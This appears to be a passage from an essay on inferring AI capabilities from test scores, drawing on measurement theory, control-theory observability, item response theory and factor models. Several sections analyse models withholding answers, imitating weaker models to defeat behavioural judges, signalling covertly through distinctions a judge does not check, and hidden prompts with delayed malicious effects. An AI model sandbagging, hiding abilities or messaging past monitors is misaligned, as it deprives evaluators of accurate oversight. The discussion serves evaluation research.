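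Correlations also change from one population to another. A high mathematics score may indicate skill in physics among models trained on a broad mix of text. If an evaluator applies the likelihood ratio from those models to one trained almost entirely on proofs, she will probably overestimate its skill in physics, because even a correct updating rule gives a wrong estimate when the probabilities come from the wrong population.

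### Influence on this particular result

The counterfactual criterion applies the earlier idea of influence to a single result. It links a hidden quantity to a test result if a different value of the quantity would have changed that result, or at least its probability. When the criterion is met, the evaluator may cite the quantity in explaining the result. For example, a model's tendency to hold back on questions about dangerous viruses could lower its score on some tests, but it would not meet the criterion for a history exam, where it has no effect on the score.

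A test can be valid under the causal definition even if the trait it measures doesn't cause each individual's score. Borsboom argues that differences in intelligence can cause differences between people's IQ scores without an individual's intelligence causing that individual's score, because psychologists use the word "intelligence" to describe how people differ from one another. Similarly, a comparison of fifty language models might show that more capable models score higher, but it would not show why a particular model scored 45.

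In the formula, if a model refuses every question, w is 1 and the score is zero, whether c is 0.2 or 0.9. Capability generally influences scores on this test, but a somewhat higher or lower capability would not have changed this score. Much the same is true of a public version of a model that refuses to attack a simulated network.

Researchers can sometimes check a counterfactual by changing something and testing again. Cronbach and Meehl describe studies that gave people a questionnaire twice, first telling them to answer truthfully and then to make themselves look good to an employer. Large differences between the two sets of answers limit what either set can show about how a person typically behaves. They also report that patients did worse on a maze test after brain operations, but no worse on conventional verbal tests. The maze's designer, Stanley Porteus, argued from this that his test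 was the better measure of planning.

A change in score after an intervention also needs interpretation. Cronbach and Meehl take an example from the psychologist Harold Gulliksen. When coaching raises a pupil's test score, the test has some validity as a measure of intellectual functioning if her schoolwork improves as well, but is a poor measure if only the score rises. An evaluator who raises a model's score by adding worked examples to the prompt also has to interpret the gain. The examples may have brought out an ability the model already had, taught it something new, or only shown it how to format its answers.

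A true counterfactual can be unhelpful. The withholding model would have averaged 90 if it had withheld nothing, but an evaluator who sees 45 marks can't learn this from them. The criterion can also miss a real influence. Suppose a model recognizes an exam and refuses to answer, but a safety filter would have blocked the same answers if the model had given them. The score would have been zero either way, so the criterion implies that recognizing the exam had no influence on it, even though that is what stopped the answers. Philosophers who analyse causation in terms of counterfactuals have long struggled with backup causes of this kind.

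### Calibrated instruments

To infer the value of a hidden quantity c from a test result, an evaluator needs to know how the result varies with c. *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement* (Tal, 2013) starts from the distinction between an instrument's indications and the measurement outcomes that people infer from them. Perrier applies the same distinction to AI.

Inferring the value of a hidden quantity from a test result requires a calibration function, which relates the possible values of the quantity, the possible test results, and the possible values of outside influences. People who model the measuring process differently will derive different functions, and so infer different values from the same result.

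For the imaginary test, s = c(1 − w) is the calibration function, and w is an outside influence. Rearranging it gives

c = s / (1 − w)

When s = 0.45, the calculated capability is 0.45 when w = 0, 0.6 when w = 0.25, and 0.9 when w = 0.5.

Suppose a laboratory calibrates the test on twenty models whose capabilities it knows, none of which withholds. It publishes its finding that the score matches the capability almost exactly, which is correct for those models. Another evaluator then gives the test to the withholding model and infers a capability of 0.45 from its score. Because withholding never varied during calibration, the laboratory could not have discovered the need to correct for it.

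### Chang's circularity problem

It is a lot to assume that a laboratory already knows the capabilities of twenty models, since it would presumably have needed a test to discover them. Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, studied the same difficulty in the history of the thermometer and called it the problem of nomic measurement.

An early experimenter might want to know whether mercury expands evenly as it warms. She can read the height of the mercury column, but to plot it against temperature she also needs a thermometer she can trust. An alcohol thermometer won't settle the matter, because she would first have to know how alcohol expands. Even if the mercury and alcohol thermometers agree at two fixed points, they are likely to disagree in between, because, as Ernst Mach noted, fluids expand at rates that are not proportional to one another. She might appeal to a theory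 of heat, but no one can test such a theory without measuring temperature.

The physicist Percy Bridgman proposed defining a quantity by the operation that measures it. Under this definition, no instrument can mismeasure the quantity it defines, and two methods of measurement yield two quantities, although Bridgman thought people could reasonably give them one name when the results agreed. Mach held that the choice of a standard thermometer fluid is a convention, and that there is no fact about which fluid expands most evenly until people have made that choice. Tal answers that experiments constrained the choice much more than Mach's view suggests. Scientists in the middle of the nineteenth century settled on air after detailed work had shown that some thermometer fluids gave more reproducible results than others.

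Chang accepts the circularity but argues that it does no harm, because people repeat the process many times and improve something each time. He calls these repetitions epistemic iterations. People began with a sense of hot and cold, which gave them a crude and sometimes ambiguous ordering of objects. They built thermoscopes, which show changes in heat without a numbered scale, and checked them against that sense. Thermometers later made the concept of temperature more precise. With more stable instruments, scientists could test their theories more strictly, and the improved theories helped them build better instruments.

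Cronbach and Meehl give much the same account and call the process bootstrapping. The height of a mercury column roughly matched how hot things felt, different observers got the same readings, and samples of the same material always melted at nearly the same reading. Eventually the kinetic theory of heat explained why mercury expands. By then nobody would have trusted touch over a thermometer, although touch was the original standard. They compare this to Alfred Binet's intelligence scale, which psychologists first valued because it tended to agree with teachers' judgments. If a child later scored 135 and three teachers called her stupid, psychologists would look for what had misled the teachers.

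Circularity can often be avoided when the question is narrow. For example, using a mercury thermometer to test whether objects expand when heated seems circular, because the thermometer itself relies on mercury expanding. Allan Franklin and his co-authors solve this by checking the mercury thermometer against a constant-volume gas thermometer, which doesn't depend on thermal expansion (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

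It is less clear whether iteration would work as well for minds or language models. Tal doubts that it will work for questionnaires about well-being, partly because ethical considerations bear on what they should measure. There is also a risk of regress, which Hathcoat illustrates with an example from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm. Someone who sorts good apples from bad by colour must already have another way to tell which apples are good before she can check whether colour works. Similarly, a developer who validates a new benchmark against an older one has to say what validated the older one.

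One way to stop the regress is to use a task so close to what people care about that it needs little further validation. If the worry is that a model can find flaws in real software, an evaluator can test whether it finds any. The result only shows the minimum the model can do, because the model may hold back on this task too. Early thermometer makers didn't face this problem. Borsboom remarks that people, unlike rods, tend to change their behaviour when they notice that someone is measuring them.

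### Empirical grounding

Van Fraassen's 2012 criterion of empirical grounding applies to the quantity more than to any single test. He asks that the quantities in a theory be clearly and feasibly related to measurement. As Tal explains his view, a measurement locates an object within a range of possible states that a theory provides, usually in a region of that range rather than at a single point. The measurement's outcome is adequate only if the theory can coherently explain how the instrument's readings reflect those states.

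People can investigate a quantity that meets the criterion by several methods and compare the results. Cronbach and Meehl mention that physicists speak of the temperature of the sun and of a gas in a room, although no single procedure measures both. Physicists can do this because their theory links the different procedures to one quantity.

The c in the formula doesn't meet this standard yet, because "what the model could answer if it tried" doesn't specify which tools the model has, how many attempts it gets, or whether anyone may train it further. An evaluator could make c measurable by defining it as the share of questions that the model answers correctly at least once in six attempts, after a week of extra training on similar questions. But the easiest definition to measure may be far from what readers of an evaluation want to know. For example, "the score on this test with this prompt"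 is fully grounded but provides no information about withholding.

### Two models with the same score

Suppose the model gets exactly 45 of the 100 questions right on the imaginary test. Before the test, an evaluator gave a probability of 10% to the withholding model, 45% to the weak model, and 45% to a strong model that withholds nothing. The calculation below assumes that the questions are independent and equally hard for the model.

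| | Withholding model | Weak model | Strong model, nothing withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| c | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.9 |
| w | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected marks | 45 | 45 | 90 |
| Probability of exactly 45 marks | 8% | 8% | about 5 in 10²⁹ |
| Her confidence before the test | 10% | 45% | 45% |
| Her confidence after the score | 18% | 82% | almost 0 |
| Her confidence after a second reading flags withholding | 64% | 36% | almost 0 |

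The score almost rules out a strong model that withholds nothing, since 45 marks are more than 10²⁷ times as probable in either of the other cases. That ratio ignores the chance of a faulty answer key or a bug in the grading software. Any sensible estimate of that chance would make the ratio enormously smaller, though the score would still be strong evidence.

The evaluator has learned something about capability, since her probability that c is 0.9 has fallen from 55% to 18%. But she can't use the marks to tell the weak model from the withholding one, as with the 45% and 60% models earlier, so the odds between them stay at 4.5 to 1.

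Evoluit's article on recent debates about evaluating reasoning models similarly argues that some results fail to support a strong claim about capability because the process that produces them does not preserve the distinction the claim depends on. This problem differs from having too little evidence.

Even unlimited questions of the same kind would establish only that c(1 − w) = 0.45. Every pair of values with that product would remain possible, from c = 0.45 with w = 0 to c = 1 with w = 0.55. The test therefore gives a lower bound on capability, provided that the model didn't cheat, but no useful upper bound. Cronbach and Meehl reason in the same way about a supposed test of creativity. If it correlates at 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, and creativity by definition excludes such knowledge, at least 16% of the reliable variation in scores is irrelevant to creativity. A correlation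 of 0.60 with a relevant laboratory problem suggests that at least 36% is relevant. The relevant share is then between 36% and 84%.

To separate the two remaining cases, the evaluator needs a measurement that depends on c and w in a different way. Suppose she has a detector that flags 80% of models that withhold half their answers and 10% of models that withhold nothing. If it flags this model, the odds that the model is withholding half its answers go up by a factor of eight, and her confidence that it is doing so rises from 18% to 64%. A capability of 0.9 is now the more probable explanation for the 45 marks, which had earlier lowered her estimate of the model's capability.

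The detector helps only if it provides information that the score does not. A detector that fires whenever a model scores below half marks would flag both models equally often, so it could not distinguish them. A second benchmark on which the model withholds the same share would not help much either, because it would give the evaluator the same equation again.

She could also change the conditions of the test. Suppose she knows of a prompt that halves withholding and has no other effect. The expected share correct on a second test is then c(1 − w/2), and with two scores she can solve for capability:

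c = 2s₂ − s₁

If the second score is also 45, the estimated capability is 0.45. If it is 68, the estimate is 0.91, with a margin of error of about 0.2 because each test samples 100 questions. The withholding model is roughly 46,000 times as likely as the weak one to score 68 on the second test.

This inference depends on knowing that the prompt halves withholding. If she knows only that it reduces withholding and can't teach the model anything, a rise to 68 shows that the model had been withholding and that c is at least about 0.68, but not how much higher c is. If the score stays at 45, either the model wasn't withholding anything or the prompt didn't work. To find out how much the prompt reduces withholding, someone would have to test it on models whose withholding they already knew, which is the same problem Chang describes for temperature, here applied to w.

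| Criterion | What must hold | What it allows an evaluator to do | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal (Borsboom and colleagues) | The quantity exists, and differences in it cause differences in scores | Use differences in scores to study differences in the quantity | The test may respond just as much to something else, such as withholding |
| Probabilistic | The result is more probable under some values of the quantity than others | Update her odds between those values | Almost everything correlates, and a correlation may not hold for a new kind of model |
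| Counterfactual | Had the quantity been different, this result would have been different | Cite the quantity in explaining this result | The score alone may not reveal that the condition holds, and a backup cause can hide a real influence |
| Calibration (Tal) | Someone has established how the test responds to known values and to outside influences | Report a value with an uncertainty | An influence that never varied during calibration goes uncorrected |
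| Empirical grounding (van Fraassen) | Theory relates the quantity clearly and feasibly to measurement | Investigate the quantity by several methods and compare the results | The version that is easy to measure may not be the one that matters |

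## When outputs can reveal a hidden state

Engineers worked on a narrower form of this question decades before anyone evaluated a language model. They often know exactly how a machine works but must work out its state from its outputs alone. Control theorists call a system observable if its outputs are enough to determine its state, even if no person or instrument ever detects that state directly.

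### Moore's machines

In 1956 the mathematician Edward F. Moore described thought experiments on simple machines that take an input, change state and show an output. The experimenter has a complete plan of the machine but only one copy of it. The university notes *Inexhaustible uncertainty* explain Moore's proof that the experimenter may be unable to find out which state the machine started in, even though for any two states, some experiment can tell them apart.

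Four states, two buttons and a lamp are enough to show how this happens.

| State | Lamp | After the red button | After the blue button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | state 4 | state 3 |
| 2 | off | state 1 | state 3 |
| 3 | off | state 4 | state 4 |
| 4 | on | state 2 | state 2 |

If the lamp is off, the machine is in state 1, 2 or 3. Pressing red turns the lamp on unless the machine was in state 2. But it also sends states 1 and 3 to the same state, so no later press can show which of them the machine was in. Pressing blue identifies state 3 but merges states 1 and 2 in the same way. The first press may therefore destroy the information that the other button would have given.

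With two copies of the machine in the same state, the experimenter could press red on one and blue on the other, then identify the state from the two lamps. Evaluators of language models can usually run this kind of test, because they can copy the weights and restart from the same text repeatedly. An AI agent that has edited files and kept notes during a long task is more like Moore's single machine, unless someone has also saved a copy of its environment.

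### Kalman's rank test

Rudolf Kalman introduced observability for systems whose state is a list of numbers. The lecture notes *Controllability and Observability* date the idea to 1960 and connect it to the rank of a matrix. In the simplest version, a fixed rule A updates the hidden numbers x at each step, and a fixed rule C combines them into the output y:

x(t+1) = A x(t)

y(t) = C x(t)

Each output gives an equation about the starting values of x. If there are n hidden numbers, the test is to stack C, CA, CA² and so on up to CAⁿ⁻¹ in one matrix and find its rank, which is the number of independent equations. The outputs determine the starting state if the rank is n, but if it is lower, no number of additional outputs will determine it.

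Suppose two hidden numbers, 3 and 7, stay constant and the output is their sum, so it is 10 at every step. Raising either number by 1 would change every output to 11, so both numbers influence every output. But 5 and 5 would also give 10 every time, as would 1 and 9. The observability matrix has two identical rows, (1 1) and (1 1), so its rank is 1, and a million readings provide no more information than one. The readings still rule out every pair that doesn't add up to 10, and someone who already knew one number could calculate the other.

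The imaginary test of 100 questions has the same structure. Taking logarithms of s = c(1 − w) gives

log s = log c + log(1 − w)

so the score reveals the sum of two hidden numbers, one for capability and one for withholding.

If the second number halves at each step instead of staying constant, the outputs are 10 and then 6.5. Now there are two different equations, and their only solution is 3 and 7. The prompt that halved withholding in the earlier example helped for the same reason.

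What the observer measures also matters. If a car moving at a constant velocity is at 10 metres at one moment and 13 metres a second later, its velocity is 3 metres per second, so position readings reveal both hidden numbers, position and velocity. Velocity readings never reveal the position, because a car in Leeds and a car in Lisbon can show the same speedometer reading. This is easy to predict, since position has no effect on a speedometer. The problem is harder to predict with the sum, because the hidden numbers do affect the output and still can't be recovered.

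The rank test requires knowing A and C. Kalman (1963), in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, asked what an experimenter could learn without knowing them. She starts with the system at rest, applies a short, sharp pulse to each input in turn and records the outputs. Kalman showed that for linear systems these recordings determine only the part of the system that the inputs can affect and that affects the outputs. Many different systems, some with extra hidden parts, could have produced the same recordings. She can look for the smallest system that fits, but the recordings don't show that it is the real one. Kalman also found that a stable system and an unstable one can give the same recordings for some systems whose rules change over time.

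A developer testing its own language model has all the weights, so it knows the rule, but the rule is far from linear. Later researchers extended the rank test to nonlinear systems that change smoothly, but text models don't change smoothly because their tokens are discrete.

### Language models as dynamical systems

Liu, Soatto and colleagues (2024) asked in *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models* whether a language model is observable in the sense used in control theory. To their knowledge, nobody had studied this before.

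Liu and colleagues treat the contents of a model's context window, the stretch of text it can take in at once, as the system's state. As each new token is added, the oldest one drops out. Suppose the window holds four tokens and begins as "my dog likes to". If the model adds "chase", "cats", "at" and "night", the window then contains only those four words. So once the model has produced as many tokens as the window holds, the reader can see its whole state in its latest outputs. Before that, part of the window is still the prompt, which the reader knows if she wrote it.

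Liu and colleagues reserve the term "mental state" for the activations, because the window is only a copy of the text. There are far more activations than tokens, and they never appear in the output. But the model computes them from the window by a fixed rule, so anyone who has the window and the weights can compute them again. Only one sequence of activations is then consistent with the text. (The "feelings" of the title are sequences of activations that the text does not reveal. Liu and colleagues adapted this from a dictionary definition, partly in jest, and say they are not suggesting that language models are sentient.)

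The argument works because everything the model carries from one step to the next passes through visible words. Liu and colleagues describe two changes that make it fail. One is a system prompt, which is text that the company running the model puts before the user's words without showing it to her, so part of the window is permanently hidden from her. The other is continuous feedback, in which the model feeds a list of real numbers back into itself instead of a word. They construct a model of this kind that gives the same output from every starting text, which proves that a model with continuous feedback can be unobservable, though others might still be observable.

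One experiment tested how much a system prompt can hide by trying 100 different single-token hidden prompts on two publicly available models, GPT-2 and LLaMA-2-7B. The user prompts were sentences from a standard dataset, and the models always output the most probable next token. The researchers then looked for the largest group of hidden prompts that produced identical text, even after 100 tokens.

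| What the user doesn't know | Largest indistinguishable group, GPT-2 | Largest indistinguishable group, LLaMA-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden prompt of one ordinary token | about 35% | about 20% |
| A hidden prompt made by averaging ten random tokens | about 70% | about 15% |
| A setting that controls how the model feeds its last step back into the hidden prompt | about 80% | about 30% |

So about 35 of the 100 one-token prompts produced identical text from GPT-2, although the activations differed in each case. These percentages are now mainly of historical interest because both models are small and old, and a single token in front of a sentence often makes little difference to what follows. Real system prompts can be pages long and probably have more effect on the output. A user who could see the probability of each possible token, not only the one selected, could probably also distinguish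 more of the hidden prompts.

The choice of user prompt made a large difference. Liu and colleagues used an optimization method to search for a user prompt that would make GPT-2's outputs differ as much as possible from one hidden prompt to another. With the best one they found, the largest group of hidden prompts with indistinguishable outputs fell to about 1% of a pool of 1,000. That user prompt consisted of numbers that need not match any words, so an ordinary user couldn't have typed it. Liu and colleagues left open whether a better one would separate all the hidden prompts.

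They also built hidden prompts whose effects appear only after a delay, each in less than ten minutes on ordinary graphics cards. When a user asked LLaMA-2-7B whether large language models are dangerous, the model began with the same harmless sentences under an ordinary hidden prompt and a malicious one. Under the malicious prompt, it then told the user to visit a website. An evaluator who read only the opening sentences would have found no difference between the two outputs.

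A developer that has the weights and knows its own system prompt can recompute an ordinary text model's activations, which makes the model about as observable as a system can be. But recomputed activations, like saved ones, still need interpreting. A similar problem arises in Kalman's account of linear systems, which treats the state as an abstract quantity that can be described in many coordinate systems. All of them predict the same outputs, so recovering the state's values in one of them does not determine which description is meaningful.

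Knowing a model's state is also not enough to determine what it could do with other inputs. When a model is about to answer "Paris", anyone with the weights can compute its state exactly, but whether it can write malware depends on what the same weights would do with a different input. Finding out requires trying other inputs and judging the replies.

### What a judge can't tell apart

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026), a single-author preprint published in October, studies the limits of the judge. Most of its proofs take only a few lines, so its value for evaluation depends mainly on whether its assumptions fit real models.

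Mahran describes every agent, whether a judge or a model under test, by a partition, which sorts inputs into groups whose members the agent cannot tell apart. One partition refines another if each of its groups lies entirely inside a group of the other. The central assumption is that an agent gives the same reply to every input in a group.

Mahran's example has twenty inputs, each a worked solution to a mathematics problem. For each final answer from 0 to 9, there is one solution with valid reasoning and one with flawed reasoning. The judge's rubric covers only the final answer, so she sees ten groups of two solutions that she can't tell apart. In what Mahran calls an echo test, she sends the model a solution and accepts any reply that she can't distinguish from it, which here means any solution with the same final digit.

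| Model | What it reads | What it replies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reader | reasoning and answer | a valid solution with the same answer | passes all 20 |
| Answer reader | answer only | a valid solution with the same answer | passes all 20 |
| Misreader | answer only, mistaking 8 for 3 | the same solution for 3 and for 8 | fails on 3 or on 8 |
| Full misreader | reasoning and answer, mistaking 8 for 3 | a solution with the same final digit for 3 and for 8 | fails on 3 or on 8 |

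The full reader and the answer reader give identical replies to all twenty inputs, so the judge can't discover that one of them understands the reasoning. Mahran calls this emulation from above. A model whose partition refines the judge's can always work out which of her groups an input belongs to, by ignoring the distinctions that she doesn't draw. It then sends back a standard member of that group. If P(s) is how the model perceives input s, h converts this into how the judge would perceive it, and ρ picks a standard reply for each of her groups, the model's reply is

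reply(s) = ρ(h(P(s)))

The misreaders don't have that option. A solution ending in 3 and one ending in 8 look the same to them, so their replies to both must end in the same digit. No final digit is acceptable for both, so the judge will find a failure if she tries one of each. Mahran calls this detection from below. The two results differ because an agent has to draw a distinction to act on it, but may also draw one and ignore it.

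Passing the echo test on every input therefore shows that the model can draw every distinction the judge draws, but not whether it can draw any others. Failing is conclusive only if the model was trying to pass and knew what the judge would accept. Mahran also proves that no other test this judge can grade would establish more about which inputs a model can tell apart. Working harder to elicit the model's abilities doesn't help either, because the limit is in the judge. If she draws too few distinctions for the job, she gets no warning, because a pass looks exactly as it would with an adequate judge.

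The argument also applies when a model imitates a weaker model instead of matching the judge. If it can draw every distinction that the weaker model draws, some way of replying would copy the weaker model exactly. No behavioural test could then tell the two apart, however many questions the evaluator asked and however well she graded the answers. Mahran concludes that a safety case that relies on behaviour alone to show that a model lacks an ability has to assume that the model is cooperating.

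This conclusion concerns only what behaviour can prove. An evaluator may still have good reasons to think imitation unlikely, such as the model's small size or the lack of any incentive in its training to hold back.

### Flagging honest models

Suppose an evaluator flags any model that fails the echo test, in order to catch models that hide their abilities. In the example, she would flag both misreaders, although neither is hiding an ability. She would never flag the full reader, even if it were hiding its grasp of the reasoning, because it passes every time. Mahran shows that, in general, an evaluator who tries every input will flag every model that can't make one of the distinctions she makes, but no model that hides its extra abilities by imitating one with only her abilities.

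This doesn't cover the most familiar kind of sandbagging, in which a model fails on purpose. The evaluator would flag such a model for failing the echo test, but she would also flag an honest model that was weak enough to fail in the same way. If she tested her detector only on models known to be holding back, it might seem to work well even though it couldn't distinguish concealment from weakness. Mahran therefore recommends a control group of honest models whose real performance matches the concealing models' faked performance.

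### Adding another judge

With a second judge who reads only the reasoning, the two judges together can tell all twenty solutions apart, which neither could do alone. A model that reads the reasoning can now show that it does. The full reader's earlier strategy of always replying with a valid solution fails on all ten flawed solutions.

The answer reader fails on the same ten because it can't identify which solutions are flawed. The judges now set a higher standard for a pass, but they still can't distinguish a model that hides its understanding of the reasoning from one that doesn't understand it.

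By Mahran's criterion, an extra observer helps exactly when it distinguishes at least one pair of inputs that the existing observers all treat as the same. A third judge who reads only the final answer would therefore add nothing to the first two. Asking the same AI judge five times may average out random errors, but it doesn't let the judge notice anything new. A panel of mediocre judges who miss different things, however, can distinguish inputs that its best member can't. The criterion doesn't measure how useful a distinction is, so even a judge who notices only the font would meet it.

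The same reasoning applies when the model controls one of the sources an evaluator relies on. Suppose a log that the model can't alter records the final answer, and the model reports both the answer and whether its reasoning was valid. By comparing the two sources, the evaluator can detect a false report of 3 when the log shows 8, but can't detect a lie about the reasoning, because the log doesn't cover it. In general, if the evaluator checks the sources against each other and the model can't indirectly influence the ones outside its control, the model can hide only the distinctions that none of those sources record.

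A model could also send messages through differences the judge doesn't check. It might give a valid solution to mean "yes" and a flawed one to mean "no", always with the right final answer, and a judge who reads only final answers wouldn't notice. Swapping 3s and 8s as a code would be riskier, because a judge who only counts how often each digit appears would miss it only as long as 3 and 8 are equally common.

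### Testing the assumptions

In the example, the judge can try all twenty inputs. If she sampled only five at random, she would miss both solutions ending in 8 about 55% of the time, and would then pass a misreader that always answers 3 for them. A language model has so many possible inputs that an evaluator can try only a tiny fraction of them, and Mahran does not estimate how many an evaluator would need to try. So real evaluations rarely establish even the floor with certainty.

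A more basic problem with applying the floor to language models is that most of them can repeat a short text word for word, whether or not they understand it. A system that can copy its input passes the echo test on everything, since copying separates every input from every other. Mahran acknowledges that the test certifies discrimination and not competence. The floor is therefore of little use for weak language models, which will usually get questions wrong for reasons the theory doesn't describe, such as being unable to do the algebra in a problem they can repeat perfectly. The lack of a ceiling matters more, and it holds even for models that can copy.

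Mahran also assumes that the model has no memory between probes, so the same input always gets the same reply. He handles random sampling by treating the random seed as part of the input. If the judge can't fix the seed, a misreader that answers 3 or 8 at random has at most a 1 in 4 chance of passing one question of each kind. If she asks each question three times, the chance falls to at most 1 in 64.

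Memory can improve a misreader's odds. A misreader that remembers the first question could answer 3 the first time and 8 the second. If the judge asks the two questions in random order, it passes both half the time, and if she always asks them in the same order, it could pass every time. She could treat the whole conversation so far as the input, but then no input would occur twice, and she would be even less able to try them all. Memory therefore weakens detection from below. It also seems unlikely to help her find a ceiling, because a strong model with a memory could ignore it and imitate the weaker one as before.

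Perhaps the most doubtful assumption is that the model can work out the imitation. Mahran proves that a suitable way of replying exists, but says that whether the model can compute it is a separate question. To pass as a weaker model on a chemistry exam, a model would need to know which questions the weaker one gets wrong and what it says instead. Researchers have trained models to approximately match a weaker model's results, which is less than the theorem requires.

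To recognize an imperfect imitation of a weak model, an evaluator needs to know how honest weak models behave, because any pattern of replies could have come from some honest model with odd weaknesses. If honest weak models nearly always do better on question 12 than on question 40, a model that fails question 12 and passes question 40 deserves a closer look. She would have less evidence for judging a new model that is more capable than any before it, since there may be few comparable honest models. She could also train the model further or add noise to its weights, and see whether its score rises. Mahran's result covers only a model that stays fixed, so it doesn't rule out exposing a hidden ability this way.

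## Inferring capabilities from test scores

A score of 45 out of 100 describes what a model did on a test. Whether it also describes what the model can do depends partly on what "can" means, and researchers use the word in several ways.

### What it means to have a capability

The simplest view equates a capability with a score under a stated protocol, which fixes the model version, prompt, tools, number of attempts and scoring rule. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) refines this view by sorting test questions into "capability slices", groups with similar conditions, and defining capability as the model's consistent pattern of behaviour over one or more slices. Under this definition, one wrong answer doesn't show a lack of capability, since ambiguous wording or a fault in reading the answer could have caused it.

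The score view is attractive because anyone can check a claim about capability by repeating the protocol. But it implies that each new prompt measures a different capability. If a model scores 45 with one prompt and 60 with another, someone who holds this view has no grounds for saying that the first prompt understated what the model could do. Bridgman's definitions of quantities by the operations used to measure them had the same problem.

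*Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues, 2026) compares a benchmark score to a temperature reading taken by someone with no theory of heat. She dips eight indicators into a cup of tea, including tubes of unknown liquids, a piece of chocolate and two people's hands. Five react, so she reports that the tea has a temperature of 62.5%. Hotter tea would tend to get a higher number, but the same tea might also get a higher number with a different set of indicators, and she has no basis for extending the scale to hotter or colder drinks.

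Voudouris and colleagues think of a capability as a disposition, like fragility. A wine glass is fragile because it would probably break if someone struck it hard enough, even if nobody ever does. A model's capability at arithmetic similarly consists in how its chance of success would change as the problems became more demanding. They write this as

p(v | π, θ)

where v is the behaviour, π stands for features of the context, such as the number of digits in a sum, and θ for hidden properties of the system. To measure the disposition, an evaluator holds the model fixed, varies π and records how often v occurs. She doesn't need to know how the model works inside, just as an engineer can find the force that breaks a glass without explaining why it breaks.

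This view distinguishes capabilities, which are revealed by varying a task's demands, from propensities, which are revealed by varying the incentives. It also requires evaluators to specify which system they are assessing. A fragile glass in a padded box is still fragile, although the glass and box together may survive a fall. Similarly, a model behind a safety filter may have a capability that the model and filter together lack. Perhaps most usefully, a disposition describes how a system would behave even in situations that nobody can safely test. Engineers estimate a material's strength without pushing it to catastrophic failure, and an evaluator could vary harmless tasks that make the same demands as a dangerous one and extrapolate from the results.

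Voudouris and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows which features of the context matter. If an evaluator assumes that longer sums are harder, when the model's errors actually come from carrying digits, her curve would be wrong for long sums with no carrying. No one would notice such a mistake on tasks that can't be tested, where extrapolation is most useful.

In 2024 the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin proposed that a model has the capability to do a task if it would reliably succeed when trying to do it. People talk about human abilities in the same way when they say that a good swimmer can swim, even while she is sitting on a sofa. Likewise, a model that refuses to write malware may still be able to write it.

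It is hard to say what "trying" amounts to for a language model. In practice, an evaluator has to choose a prompt or some other set-up to stand in for it. If the prompt is too weak, she will miss abilities that the model has, but if it is too generous, it may supply the ability. For example, almost any model would succeed with a prompt that contains the answer. Philosophers have also long objected to conditional accounts of human ability. A woman with a severe phobia of spiders might pick one up if she tried, but she may be unable to try, so it seems odd to say that she can do it.

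The disposition view and the conditional view are fairly compatible, since trying can be one of the conditions under which a disposition shows itself. On both views, a score is only evidence about a capability, so an evaluator needs a statistical model to infer the capability from the score.

### Ability and difficulty

A percentage treats every question alike. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, assigns a difficulty b to each question and an ability θ to each test-taker. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, the probability of a correct answer is a logistic function of the difference between them:

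p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

A model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0. A model would need an ability of 3 to have the same chance on a question of difficulty 2, so two models that both score 73% on different tests can have very different abilities.

The chance of a correct answer depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty. It is 73% whether ability is 1 and difficulty is 0 or ability is 101 and difficulty is 100, so no amount of test data could distinguish the two cases. The scale therefore needs a fixed reference point, which Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, provide by assuming that abilities across the models they test have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

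A common extension gives each question a second number, its discrimination a, which sets how steeply the chance of success rises with ability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Suppose two questions both have difficulty 0, but the discrimination parameter a is 2 for the first and 0.5 for the second. Two models can each get one question right and still receive different ability estimates. The best-fitting ability is about 0.86 for a model that gets only the first question right, and about −0.86 for a model that gets only the second right.

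The information a question provides about a model's ability is a²p(1 − p), where p is the model's chance of answering correctly and a is how sharply the question separates ability levels. This is largest when p is 50% and about 25 times smaller when p is 99%. Adaptive tests therefore pick questions near the test-taker's level, and a benchmark on which every model scores close to 100% hardly separates them. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) found that transcripts from such benchmarks still carry signals of capability. In some domains, these signals appeared in the models' reasoning and tool use but not in their messages.

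AI researchers usually apply item response theory by estimating ability and difficulty together from a table of passes and failures. Voudouris and colleagues object that a high difficulty then means only that many models failed the question. Two questions with the same difficulty may need different skills, and nobody can use the number to write a new question that is equally hard.

Another objection is that a model's measured ability can change when other models are added to the analysis. Suppose three models have abilities of −1, 0 and 1, and a fourth is added with an ability of 4. If the mean has to stay at 0, the first three drop to −2, −1 and 0 although none of them has changed. This shift is harmless if everyone knows about it, because the gaps between the models stay the same. A more serious risk is that question difficulties estimated from one family of similar models may be wrong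 for a new kind of model.

METR's time horizon comes from an item response model that measures a task's difficulty by the logarithm of the time a human takes to do it. Because these times come from people, the scale is in minutes, and testing a new AI model doesn't change the difficulty of old tasks. But human time can't be the only thing that makes a task hard for AI models, since their time horizons are much shorter for visual computer use than for software.

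### Factors behind many scores

Models take many different tests, and a single ability may not explain all the results. Factor models allow for several. They treat each score as a weighted sum of hidden factors plus an error:

B = LF + E

B is a table of scores with a row for each test and a column for each model. L contains the loadings, the weights that measure how much each test depends on each factor. F contains each model's level on each factor, and E contains the errors.

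The scores don't determine the factors uniquely. Suppose a model's level is 3 on an arithmetic factor and 1 on a vocabulary factor. Someone else might instead use a general factor and a "tilt" towards numbers, on which the same model's levels are about 2.83 and 1.41.

| Test | Loadings on arithmetic and vocabulary | Loadings on general and tilt | Predicted score, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums | 1 and 0 | 0.71 and 0.71 | 3 |
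| Word meanings | 0 and 1 | 0.71 and −0.71 | 1 |
| Word problems | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.71 and 0 | 2 |

Mathematicians call this change of description a rotation. If R is any rotation, the new loadings are LR, the new factor levels are R⁻¹F, and

(LR)(R⁻¹F) = LF

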